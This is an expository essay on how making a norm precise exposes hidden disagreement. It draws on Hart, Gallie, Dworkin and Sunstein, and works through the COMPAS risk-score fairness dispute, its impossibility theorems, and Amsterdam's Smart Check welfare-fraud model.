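# When making a norm precise reveals that people never agreed on it

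## How people can agree on a norm without agreeing on what it requires

A norm is a standard for how to act or decide, such as "treat equal cases equally" or "drive carefully". People often agree on the wording of a norm, then find that they meant different things by it when someone has to turn it into a formula, a score or a computer program. Lawyers and philosophers have studied this problem for decades. It has become more pressing as hospitals, courts, welfare offices and carmakers hand decisions to software, and as companies write rules for how AI models should behave.

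Almost everyone agrees, for example, that worse crimes deserve heavier punishment. In the 1980s the US Sentencing Commission had to turn that idea into numerical guidelines, and it relied on past practice instead of working out its own ranking of crimes. *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein, 1994) quotes an explanation from Stephen Breyer, a former commissioner who later joined the Supreme Court. Breyer suggested that if you listed all crimes in order of the punishment they merit and asked your friends to do the same, the lists wouldn't match.

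Breyer's friends all accept the norm but differ on its operationalization, the step that turns a norm into something people can measure or compute, whether a definition, a threshold, a weight, a formula or a program. Each list rests on a reading, one precise interpretation of what makes a crime worse. A norm is underdetermined when its wording and accepted purposes allow two or more readings that give different answers in the case at hand, so the same norm can be underdetermined in some cases and not in others. Every list will put murder above shoplifting, so the norm is clear enough for that pair, but it may not be for burglary and tax fraud. If the friends already differed over what the norm requires, but nobody had noticed because they had only ever stated it in general terms, they had a latent disagreement.

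People seem to be bad at noticing such differences. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) collected people's judgments of how similar things are and what features they have, and used these to estimate how many versions of a concept exist in the population. They found at least ten to thirty variants of meaning even for common nouns, and a strong tendency for people to believe, wrongly, that others share their own. The study measured what people mean by words, not what they think anyone ought to do, so it is indirect evidence about norms. But people who overestimate their agreement about common nouns probably also overestimate their agreement about what "fair" means.

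### Four reasons why a norm may not settle a case

People can all agree on a norm that doesn't settle what they should do. For example, three flatmates, Ana, Ben and Chloe, agree when they move in together to split the heating bill fairly. The first winter bill is £300.

People who agree on a norm may not know what it requires because they lack a fact. Suppose housemates agree that each pays according to the number of days they spent at home, but nobody remembers who was away in January. They can't say what anyone owes, but they agree on how to work it out, and checking their old train tickets would settle the amounts.

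Or a word may have a vague boundary. Say the flatmates have agreed that long-term guests pay a share, and Ben's brother stayed for twelve days. Two nights is clearly not long-term and three months clearly is. But the meaning of "long-term" doesn't settle whether twelve days counts, and learning more about the brother wouldn't settle it either.

The best-known treatment of vague boundaries comes from the philosophy of law. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argued that general words must have a core of settled meaning, or people could not communicate, but that around this core lies a "penumbra" of debatable cases. The words do not settle those cases, so somebody has to take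 responsibility for deciding them. Hart returned to the park in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), and called this feature of general rules their open texture.

The later text also explains why better drafting would not cure it. Rule-makers labour under two handicaps: they do not know what combinations of circumstances the future will bring, and partly for that reason their own aims are indeterminate. Whoever banned vehicles had decided that peace in the park was worth the exclusion of cars. They had not decided whether it was worth disappointing children with electric toy cars, because the question had not come up. People who have never thought about toy cars have no views on them that could clash, so a rule can be underdetermined without any latent disagreement behind it. (Once the toy car arrives and a quarrel starts, it may be hard to say whether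 the exact rule revealed the quarrel or created it.)

Hart regarded fixing the meaning of every word beforehand as a vice, because it settles future questions "in advance, but also in the dark". He describes how legislatures instead require only a "fair rate" or a "safe system" of work when cases vary too much for a uniform rule. An administrative body then decides what counts as fair or safe, perhaps after an inquiry into the particular industry.

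Hart's critic Lon Fuller thought that even the settled core was less settled than it looked. *Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) discusses Fuller's counterexample, in which some citizens want to set up a military truck, in perfect working order, in the park as a war memorial. A truck is a vehicle in ordinary talk, but Fuller held that nobody could know whether the rule covered this one without asking what the rule was for. The definition of an underdetermined norm includes accepted purposes because a purpose can settle a question that the words leave open, or raise doubt where the words seemed clear.

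The flatmates may also find that two norms they accept conflict. Suppose all three take "fairly" to mean equal shares, so that each owes £100, but the other two promised Ana when she moved in that heating would never cost her more than £80. All three think they should split the bill fairly and keep promises, but this month they cannot do both.

The philosopher Henry Richardson proposed in 1990 that people deal with such conflicts by specifying norms, which means replacing a norm with a more detailed version. They add clauses about what, when, how, by whom or to whom, until the norms no longer conflict in the case at hand. *Combining value of information analysis and ethical argumentation*, a paper on the ethics of clinical research, summarizes one of Richardson's examples. A child is born with severe malformations, and the parents sincerely wish to let the child die by withholding food and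 fluids. Three norms bear on the case: it is generally wrong to kill innocent persons, we should generally respect parents' reasonable choices regarding their children, and we should generally act in the best interest of those entrusted to our care. One person might specify the norm about parents so that a choice is reasonable only if it also serves the child. Another might narrow the norm against killing. Richardson judges a specification by how well it coheres with everything else one accepts on reflection, so specifying is a matter of reasoning rather than taste. But two people whose other commitments differ can arrive at different specifications that both pass this test.

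That limit also applies to operationalization, which means specifying a norm until it becomes a rule or a number. *Pandemics and the precautionary principle* concedes that the principle of precaution is unclear and recommends Richardson's model of specification for turning it into moral rules, legal regulations and policies. In *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, Furlan describes how specification spread through medical ethics as a remedy for the indeterminacy of abstract principles, then raises against it the uncodifiability thesis, roughly the view that no set of rules, however detailed, captures what morality requires.

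Now suppose the flatmates never agreed on what "fairly" means. Ana thinks it means equal shares. Ben thinks people should pay for what they use. Ana works from home and uses half the heating. Chloe thinks people should pay according to income. Ana earns £20,000 a year, Ben £30,000 and Chloe £50,000.

| What "fairly" means | Ana pays | Ben pays | Chloe pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | £100 | £100 | £100 |
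| By use | £150 | £75 | £75 |
| By income | £60 | £90 | £150 |

The three have held different conceptions of fairness since the day they moved in. They all know who used what and who earns what, and they aren't disagreeing about a borderline case such as twelve days. Only a difference in conceptions like this is latent disagreement in the full sense. A conflict between norms often reveals it. Ana thinks a fair split would cost her £100, which conflicts with the promise of an £80 limit. Chloe sees no conflict, because she thinks a fair split would cost Ana £60. Her puzzlement at the others' dilemma may be the first sign that the three never meant the same thing by "fair".

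### One concept, rival conceptions

The word "conception" comes from a distinction between concepts and conceptions that Rawls (1971), in *A Theory of Justice*, credits to Hart. People who disagree about justice can still agree that institutions are just when they make no arbitrary distinctions between persons in assigning basic rights and duties, and when their rules strike a proper balance between competing claims. This shared view is the concept of justice. They can agree on it because each person interprets "arbitrary" and "proper" by their own principles, which make up that person's conception of justice. Rawls wrote that the distinction "settles no important questions", though it does identify what people disagree about.

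Ronald Dworkin developed the distinction between concepts and conceptions further in a 1972 essay in The New York Review of Books, written against President Nixon's call for judges who would read the US Constitution strictly. Dworkin imagined telling his children not to treat others unfairly. He would have examples in mind, but he would expect the children to apply the instruction to situations he could not have thought of. If one of them convinced him that something he had considered fair was unfair, he would say that his instruction had covered it all along. This instruction appeals to the concept of fairness. If he had instead told them to decide hard cases by Jeremy Bentham's utilitarian ethics, he would have laid down a conception of fairness, and his own view would have been central to the instruction. Dworkin insisted that the two instructions differ in kind, not only in detail.

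Dworkin concluded from this that constitutional clauses on equal protection or cruel punishment appeal to concepts and are not failed attempts at precise rules. Adding detail would turn such an appeal into something else rather than make it more precise. If he is right, a programmer who replaces "split the bill fairly" with a formula changes the instruction as well as its wording. The original instruction left each flatmate to work out what fairness demands, whereas the programmer has now decided that for them. On Dworkin's account, the original instruction still doesn't let people do as they like. Someone who appeals to a concept assumes that one conception of it is better than another, so people who try to meet the standard may fail.

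The philosopher W. B. Gallie was more doubtful that anyone could ever show which conception is better. His *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) begins with an invented sport, something like skittles, that has no points or judges. "The champions" are the side that plays best. One side concentrates on speed, another on direction, and others on height, swerve or spin. Nobody can bowl with speed alone, so every side gives each feature some importance, but they differ in how much. Each side's supporters call their own team the champions and try to persuade the others.

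Gallie lists the conditions that make a concept essentially contested. It must express approval of some achievement. The achievement must have several parts, which people can reasonably rank in different orders of importance, and it must be open to change in circumstances that nobody can predict. People who use the concept must also know that others contest their use, and have some understanding of the others' criteria. Democracy is one of Gallie's examples. It may mean above all that a majority can remove the government, that every citizen has an equal chance of office, or that citizens take a continuous part in political life. Gallie thought social justice was unusual in having only two rival descriptions, one based on rewarding merit and the other on co-operating to secure everyone a decent life. Parents use both, praising children sometimes for showing their worth and sometimes for helping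 others.

Gallie added two more conditions to answer the objection that people who argue over such a word have muddled two concepts and only need to separate them. First, all sides must trace their use of the word to a common model whose authority they accept, as many political movements look back to the French Revolution. Second, it must be plausible that their rivalry keeps the original achievement alive or improves it. The second condition may well fail, since Gallie admits that the competition could frustrate the activity it concerns or do more harm than good.

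The rivals in Gallie's account know that they are rivals, unlike people in a latent disagreement. But in a footnote Gallie describes an earlier stage, when one person applies the word with one description of the achievement in mind and others accept the application while thinking of a different description. Gallie also remarks that a points system for the championship would be difficult, if not impossible, to operate, because nobody can say whether one side's progress in speed outdoes another's in direction. A score requires exactly that comparison, which is made by setting weights, the numbers that fix how much one consideration counts against the others.

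### How such agreements hold together

Agreements of this kind are common, and Sunstein's account helps explain why they last. Sunstein calls an agreement on a principle or an outcome "incompletely theorized" when the people who share it disagree about the rest of the reasoning. In the two main forms, people agree on a principle but not on what it requires in particular cases, or on an outcome but not on the principle that justifies it.

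People can agree on an abstraction but disagree about what follows from it. For example, people who agree that murder is wrong disagree about abortion, and people who favour racial equality disagree about affirmative action. Sunstein points out that this kind of agreement is what allows legislatures to create large regulatory agencies. Legislators agree that regulation must be "feasible" or "reasonable", or must provide "a margin of safety", and people who took no part in the agreement must later decide what that means. Sunstein (2007) argues in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* that constitutions depend on the same device, which lets nations whose citizens disagree about fundamental matters still adopt freedom of speech and equality under the law.

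In the other form, people agree on an outcome and not on why it is right. Some want to protect endangered species out of duty to nature, some for the stability of ecosystems, some because an obscure plant may yield a medicine. They can pass the same law. Sunstein thinks courts live mainly on agreements of this sort, since judges with different philosophies have to decide many cases quickly and go on working together. When they disagree on an abstraction, according to Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, they move to something more particular. (The lecture also allows for a middle case, in which people share a principle such as the ban on racial discrimination while disagreeing both about the theory behind it and about its application.)

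Formalization strains both forms of agreement. Agreement on an abstraction fails, as one would expect, when the parties have to apply it. Agreement on an outcome is sturdier as long as the cases stay close to those the parties had in mind. But a formula must also give answers for cases that nobody has discussed, and those answers depend on the reasons the parties left out. The allies on endangered species would probably disagree over a program that ranked species for funding from a limited budget, because an unremarkable beetle with a promising toxin would rank high on one ally's list and low on another's.

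Someone still has to write the program or set up the spreadsheet for the heating bill. That person, or an AI model doing the same job, can respond in three ways. They can flag the ambiguity, telling the people concerned that the norm has several readings and that the answer depends on which one applies. They can defer, leaving the choice of reading to a person or body entitled to make it. Or they can choose one reading and act on it, with or without saying so.

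## Criminal risk scores and fairness criteria that cannot all be met

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants by how likely they are to reoffend. In 2016 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, accused it of bias against Black defendants, and Northpointe, the company that sold it, denied it. Both sides accepted that a risk score should be fair, and both analysed the same records from Broward County, Florida. They reached opposite conclusions because they measured fairness differently.

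### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high, and Broward County uses them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the scores come from 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. None of the questions is about race. The company that makes COMPAS, now called equivant, later disputed the number in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, stating that most of the 137 items concern defendants' needs and are not used to predict risk. The company keeps its calculations secret, so outsiders had to compare the scores with what defendants went on to do.

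ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes that comparison. The reporters obtained two years of scores through a public records request and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. They counted people as reoffending if they had a new arrest within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and some other minor violations. They classified anyone with a medium or high score as high risk.

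| | Low score | Medium or high score |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants who did not reoffend | 990 | 805 |
| Black defendants who reoffended | 532 | 1,369 |
| White defendants who did not reoffend | 1,139 | 349 |
| White defendants who reoffended | 461 | 505 |

ProPublica compared error rates after grouping defendants by whether they reoffended. Of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend, 805 (45%) had been labelled high-risk, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23%). The opposite mistake favoured white defendants, as 48% of those who reoffended had a low score, compared with 28% of Black defendants who reoffended. ProPublica had counted medium scores as high-risk, which some critics thought was too low a threshold. When the reporters counted only scores of 8 and above, 16% of Black defendants who did not reoffend were still labelled high-risk, compared with 5% of white defendants.

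Northpointe looked at the right-hand column, which covers defendants labeled high-risk. Of the 2,174 Black defendants with that label, 63% reoffended, and of the 854 white defendants with it, 59% did. (ProPublica had published these figures too.) In its *Response to ProPublica*, equivant objected that the reporters chose statistics that ignored the two groups' different base rates, meaning the share of each group that reoffends. The company maintained that the correct statistics showed the scores to be equally accurate for both races. A judge could then draw much the same conclusion from a high-risk label whatever the defendant's race.

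The exact percentages need some caution because *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reported an important error in ProPublica's two-year datasets, which many later studies have reused. But other numbers would also produce the conflict between the two ways of reading the table.

### Why the measures conflict

Four definitions are enough to state the problem.

- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people who do not reoffend who nevertheless have a high-risk label.
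- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people who reoffend who have a low-risk label.
- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people with a high-risk label who reoffend.
- A score is calibrated if people with the same score reoffend at the same rate whichever group they belong to. When scores are probabilities, a stricter version also requires the rate to match the score, so that 30% of the people with a score of 30% reoffend.

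ProPublica compared false positive and false negative rates, and Northpointe compared positive predictive values. The criminologists Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp checked whether COMPAS was calibrated and found that it was.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed how the first three measures depend on one another. Take a group of N people with base rate p. Then pN of them reoffend, and the tool correctly labels pN × (1 − FNR) of those. For every correct high-risk label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken ones, because PPV is the correct share of all such labels. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the identity in Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*:

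FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the last two factors are the same for both. Only p/(1 − p) can differ, so the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

The effect is easier to see with round numbers and a wider gap. Suppose 50% of group A and 20% of group B reoffend, and the tool has a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 40% for both groups.

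| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend, high-risk label | 300 | 120 |
| Reoffend, low-risk label | 200 | 80 |
| Do not reoffend, high-risk label | 200 | 80 |
| Do not reoffend, low-risk label | 300 | 720 |
| PPV | 300 of 500 = 60% | 120 of 200 = 60% |
| FNR | 200 of 500 = 40% | 80 of 200 = 40% |
| FPR | 200 of 500 = 40% | 80 of 800 = 10% |

Among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are four times as likely to be labelled high-risk as those in group B, yet the label is equally reliable in both groups. The county could lower the cut-off for group B until 320 of its 800 members who will not reoffend were labelled high-risk, which would raise the group's false positive rate to 40%, the same as group A's. But even if the new cut-off caught all 200 of group B's reoffenders, only 200 of the 520 people labelled high-risk in that group (38%) would reoffend,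 so the label would no longer be equally reliable in both groups.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities rather than labels. They showed that no score can meet three conditions at once unless the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. The score must be calibrated in the stricter sense within each group, the average score of people who reoffend must be the same in both groups, and the average score of people who do not reoffend must also be the same in both groups.

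The proof is short. Ten people with a score of 30% have scores that add up to three, and if the score is calibrated, three of them reoffend. So the scores in a group add up to the number of people who reoffend, and the group's average score equals its base rate. Write x for the average score of people who do not reoffend and y for the average score of those who do. Then

(1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y)

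The other two conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If p differs between the groups, the equation can hold for both only when y = 1 and x = 0, which means perfect prediction. If p is the same, a score that gave everyone the base rate would meet all three conditions, though it would be useless to a judge.

The proof applies to risk estimates made by a judge's instinct as well as those made by software, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out. A county that stopped using COMPAS and left judges to estimate risk themselves would still face the same constraint.

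### How close a score can come

Courts rarely need exact equality, so it matters whether a score could nearly satisfy every criterion. Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which each condition may fail by a small proportion ε. In that case, either the base rates differ by at most f(ε), or the people who reoffend have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε), where f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4). At a tolerance of 1%, f(ε) is about 0.105. The base rates in Broward County differ by more than that, 12 points, so the score would have to be nearly perfect. At a tolerance of 5%, f(ε) is about 0.32, and the theorem no longer rules anything out for Broward County.

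Chouldechova's identity shows what such a compromise might look like. Suppose the base rates are 51% and 39%, and both groups have a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 35%. Their false positive rates are then 45% and 28%, a gap of 17 points. If the first group's PPV and FNR each rise by five points, to 65% and 40%, its false positive rate falls to 34%, and the groups differ by about five or six points on all three measures. The same changes leave a much larger gap where base rates are further apart. In the example with base rates of 50% and 20%, they would lower group A's false positive rate only from 40% to about 30%, still three times group B's.

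This arithmetic shows that the figures are consistent with each other, but a tool may not be able to achieve them from the data a court has. Moving towards them from ProPublica's figures would also mean raising the cut-off for Black defendants, lowering it for white defendants, or both. Some people would think this corrects an unfairness, and others would think it creates a new one.

Another way to resolve the conflict is to weaken one of the criteria. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose a condition called Spanning. Every calibrated score satisfies it, but so do some uncalibrated scores, and it is compatible with equal false positive and false negative rates across groups outside trivial cases. This helps only if Spanning still captures what people wanted from calibration.

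### Whether the criteria are requirements of fairness

*Fairness in machine learning* (Long 2020) argues that equal false positive rates have nothing to do with fairness. If that is right, the conflict between the criteria poses no dilemma. For example, a course might have two discussion sections in which every paper deserves either an A or a B. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and section 2 has the reverse. The grader uses one rubric for everyone, and a fifth of the Bs given in each section are mistakes. Section 1 gets 10 Bs, 2 of them wrong, and section 2 gets 20 Bs, 4 of them wrong. So 10% of the students who deserved an A in section 1 got a B, compared with 40% in section 2.

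Filbert, a section 2 student who deserved an A and got a B, complains that being in that section made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long thinks Filbert can justifiably complain about the mistake, but not about unfairness to section 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes comparative from non-comparative complaints, and on Long's view Filbert has only the non-comparative kind.

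Long argues that fairness depends on the decision threshold, which is how likely reoffending must be before a judge detains someone. In a simple model, the right threshold is the harm of wrongly detaining someone (a false positive) divided by the combined harm of that mistake and of wrongly releasing someone (a false negative). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If wrongly detaining someone is three times as bad, it is 75%. People disagree widely about how bad each mistake is. Chouldechova cites estimates that a false negative is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as a false positive, which would put the threshold between about 6% and 28%. So two people who agreed completely about fairness between races could still disagree about whom to detain.

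Long accepts that groups may need different thresholds if detention harms one of them more, and thinks it may well harm Black defendants more. In that case, the harm justifies the difference, and the base rates are irrelevant. Long also imagines a county that pays people at high risk of rearrest instead of detaining them. Equalizing false positive rates would then require a much higher threshold for Black defendants, so fewer of them would get the money.

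*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden 2021) makes a more general objection. In its example, everyone in a population is given a random coin marked with its chance of landing heads, then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. In room A, 12 people have coins marked 75% and 8 have coins marked 12.5%. In room B, 10 have coins marked 60% and 10 have coins marked 40%. The predictor predicts heads for any coin marked above 50%, regardless of the room. Nobody could make a better prediction.

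Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their marks indicate. Half the people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. Yet the false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, the false negative rates are 10% and 40%, and the PPVs are 75% and 60%. Hedden concludes that a perfectly fair predictor can violate all these criteria, so none of them is necessary for fairness. Of the eleven criteria the paper considers, calibration is the only one it does not reject. The example counts against both ProPublica's measures and equal PPV, which Northpointe relied on. It also shows that equal base rates make it possible to satisfy all the criteria but do not guarantee it.

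*People are not coins*, by Viganò, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, replies to Hedden's coin example by arguing that morally different types of prediction need different fairness constraints, as summarized by Hertweck (2023). Hedden concedes that rooms have no history of oppression and do not influence how coins land, whereas race can affect both people's behaviour and the records that a tool uses. One counterexample is still enough to refute the claim that fairness always requires equal error rates, but it is less effective against the view that fairness requires them only between groups such as races. Hedden also allows that unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness even when they are not themselves unfair.

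Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that the two sides' measures are relevant to different questions. A score that means the same thing for each group helps a judge decide what to believe about a defendant. But fairness usually concerns what the judge does, so Hellman thinks equal predictive accuracy is the wrong measure of it. Hellman looks instead at the ratio of false positives to false negatives. In ProPublica's table, this ratio is about three to two for Black defendants (805 to 532) and about three to four for white defendants (349 to 461). Hellman treats such a difference as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfairness in itself. The ratios also differ in Hedden's coin example, at three to one in room A and one to one in room B, but Hellman can accept that some suspicions turn out to be unfounded.

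Long's account offers an answer to Hellman, because beliefs guide actions. Suppose a score of 8 meant an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants and a 60% chance for Black defendants, and a judge who did not know this detained everyone with an 8. White defendants with that score would face a 20% risk of needless detention, and Black defendants a 40% risk. A badly calibrated score can therefore lead a judge to treat people unequally unintentionally.

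But calibration alone guarantees very little. In the example with two groups of 1,000, a tool could give everyone in group A a score of 50% and everyone in group B a score of 20%. The tool would be perfectly calibrated, but a judge who detained everyone scoring above 40% would detain all of group A and none of group B. In the abstract of a talk announced in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, Sharad Goel warns that calibration gives little assurance of equitable decisions, and that requiring equal error rates can harm the groups it is meant to protect.

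Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose that people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects of benefit or harm, whatever their race or other morally arbitrary traits. On this principle, the disagreement is about which features justify detention. If the relevant feature is whether someone will in fact reoffend, people of both races who will not reoffend should run the same risk of detention, and ProPublica measured the right thing. If it is how likely someone seems to reoffend, given the evidence, people with equal risk should be treated equally, which is closer to Long's view. The second answer has the practical advantage that a judge can act on it, since nobody knows at the hearing who will reoffend.

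### Whether a conflict of measures is a conflict of values

Fazelpour (2024) argues in *Disciplining Deliberation* that a trade-off between two formal measures is a conflict between two values only if the measures capture those values, and they often don't. The paper discusses trade-offs between accuracy and fairness and between accuracy and interpretability, but the argument also applies to the one between calibration and error rates.

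In one of Fazelpour's examples, the developers of a health care tool used patients' medical spending as a stand-in for their medical needs, but spending was a particularly poor guide to the needs of Black patients. A better measure of need could therefore make such a tool both fairer and more accurate about patients' needs. COMPAS has a similar weakness, because courts care about crime but the data record arrests. If police arrest Black residents more readily for the same conduct, some of the gap between 51% and 39% reflects policing, and a truer measure of crime would narrow the gap and ease the conflict between the fairness criteria.

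Fazelpour also points out that a tool is usually only one part of a decision. A judge may correct its mistakes or add to them, so equal error rates in the tool do not guarantee equal error rates in detention. Over time, equalizing rates may also backfire. A lender that equalizes approval rates by lending to people who cannot repay may damage their credit and widen the gap it set out to close.

These points weaken the claim that the theorem forces courts into a moral dilemma, but they don't refute it. The theorem applies to any predicted outcome, including perfectly measured crime, so some conflict would remain unless the true base rates were equal. A court also can't switch to the better measure, because it has no record of the crimes that never led to an arrest. Fazelpour accepts that studying the whole system will not remove every tension between values and will reveal some new ones.

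### What the dispute revealed about "fair"

The theorem proves that certain criteria conflict, but it doesn't prove that people disagreed. One person can accept both criteria and be torn between them, as the flatmates were between a fair split and their promise to Ana. ProPublica's reporters later took roughly this position. Long quotes them as writing that calibrated algorithms like COMPAS are "simultaneously fair and unfair". Northpointe maintained that ProPublica had used the wrong statistics. So the two sides did disagree about what fairness requires, although Northpointe also had a commercial reason to defend COMPAS.

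Specialists had known about the conflict for decades. Chouldechova notes that calibration was a widely accepted standard of fairness in educational and psychological testing. Long cites a 1976 paper in which Hunter and Schmidt observed that two definitions much like calibration and equal false positive rates "almost invariably conflict". If the disagreement was latent in 2016, it was latent only among people outside that field. Many of them had probably never thought about error rates, and for them the dispute may have created a disagreement, as the toy car did in Hart's park, rather than revealed one.

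Long also explains why the difference is easy to miss. Both criteria fit the same English phrase, equal rates of people wrongly predicted to be high risk, which can refer to a share of everyone labeled high risk or a share of everyone who is harmless. Even Kleinberg and colleagues wrote that their three conditions seem to ask for "variants of the same general goal", just before proving that they are incompatible.

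The philosophers' dispute is better evidence than the original one that people hold rival conceptions of fairness. Long, Hedden and Hellman all know the mathematics and have no product to sell, and it is hard to think of another fact about Broward County that would lead them to agree.

Fazelpour notes that organizations sometimes benefit from leaving such differences unsettled. A vague phrase like "good applicant" lets colleagues with different views work together, each using some discretion when deciding. A score leaves less room for discretion because someone has to set its cut-off and decide which errors to equalize, as officials found when Amsterdam tried to build a fair welfare-fraud model.

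## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare-fraud model

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to help decide which welfare applications its staff should investigate. The city had good reason to worry about fairness, because that year the Dutch public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) describes how the city consulted experts, tested the model for bias and asked benefit recipients for their views, but still abandoned the project in November 2023.

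### How the model worked

When someone in Amsterdam applies for benefits, a caseworker reads the application and can send it to investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Smart Check, the city's model, was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to run fewer investigations, have a higher share of them end in rejection, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

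The model used 15 features of each application, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. The model combined the features into a risk score and flagged any application that scored above 0.56. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the official public entry on the model, one employee then checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, another investigated it, and a third made the decision. A wrong flag could therefore lead to an intrusive investigation and a delayed payment, but nobody lost their benefits because of a flag alone.

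The designers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, each labelled by whether it had been "investigation-worthy". That norm did not itself settle which cases qualified, and the city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had applied the label more readily to foreigners, the model could learn to do the same, even without data on nationality.

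### Four measures of the same model

The city had to decide what it would mean for the model to treat groups equally. It chose to equalize the false positive share, the proportion of everyone in a group who were wrongly flagged. According to Lighthouse Reports, the investigative newsroom that audited the model, the city had considered how much a needless investigation harms people and wanted to spread that burden evenly across groups. The city rejected the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong, because it thought this measured the efficiency of the predictions rather than their effect on vulnerable groups.

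Lighthouse Reports published figures for the original model that allow a comparison of four measures.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (false positive share) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
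| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating (false positive rate) | 25.86% | 43.88% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on three of the measures. But the false discovery rate was higher for Dutch applicants, so a flag on a Dutch application was more likely to be a mistake. Someone who thinks a flag should mean the same thing for everyone, as Northpointe thought a COMPAS score should, would conclude that the model was too hard on Dutch applicants.

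The base rates explain how this can happen. The false positive share and the false positive rate count the same mistakes, but one divides them by all applicants and the other only by those who did not need investigating. Dividing the first by the second therefore gives the share who did not need investigating. For Dutch applicants that is 13.70/25.86, or 53%, and for non-Dutch applicants it is 17.68/43.88, or 40%. The base rates are what remains, about 47% and 60%. (These are rates of investigation-worthy labels in the city's data, not rates of fraud.)

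With those base rates, meeting the city's criterion would still leave a large gap in false positive rates. If the model wrongly flagged 13.70% of each group, the false positive rate would be 26% for Dutch applicants and 34% for non-Dutch applicants, because a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate. A lottery would fail the criterion. If the city investigated a random 30% of all applicants, everyone would face the same chance of investigation, but the city would needlessly investigate about 16% of Dutch applicants and 12% of non-Dutch applicants.

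The city's reason for its choice fits more than one of these measures. Concern for people who suffer needless investigations counts against the false discovery rate, but it supports the false positive rate at least as well as the false positive share. Equalizing the false positive rate spreads the burden evenly over the people who could be needlessly investigated, while equalizing the false positive share spreads it over whole groups, including people whose applications did need investigating. Two officials could both want to "spread the burden evenly" and still disagree about which measure to use.

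### Reweighting and the live pilot

The city tested the original model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The city ran the same check on its caseworkers and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

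To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Among investigation-worthy cases, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. They did the reverse among cases not worth investigating. The retrained model had almost the same false positive share for both groups, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

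The city then piloted the model on live applications, from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, though other accounts date the start to April. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and its bias had reversed. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also mostly led to more investigations rather than fewer, and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating.

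Goelzer (2024), in *Slimme Check*, gives a more favourable account of the city's final evaluation, reporting that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The sources also disagree about whether caseworkers screened the same applications as the model during the pilot. Guo and colleagues report that they did, whereas Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced them, which would have left the city with nothing to compare the model to. Lighthouse Reports had detailed results, but the city ran the newsroom's tests itself for privacy reasons and could not fully reproduce its own earlier numbers, so small differences between the figures deserve little weight.

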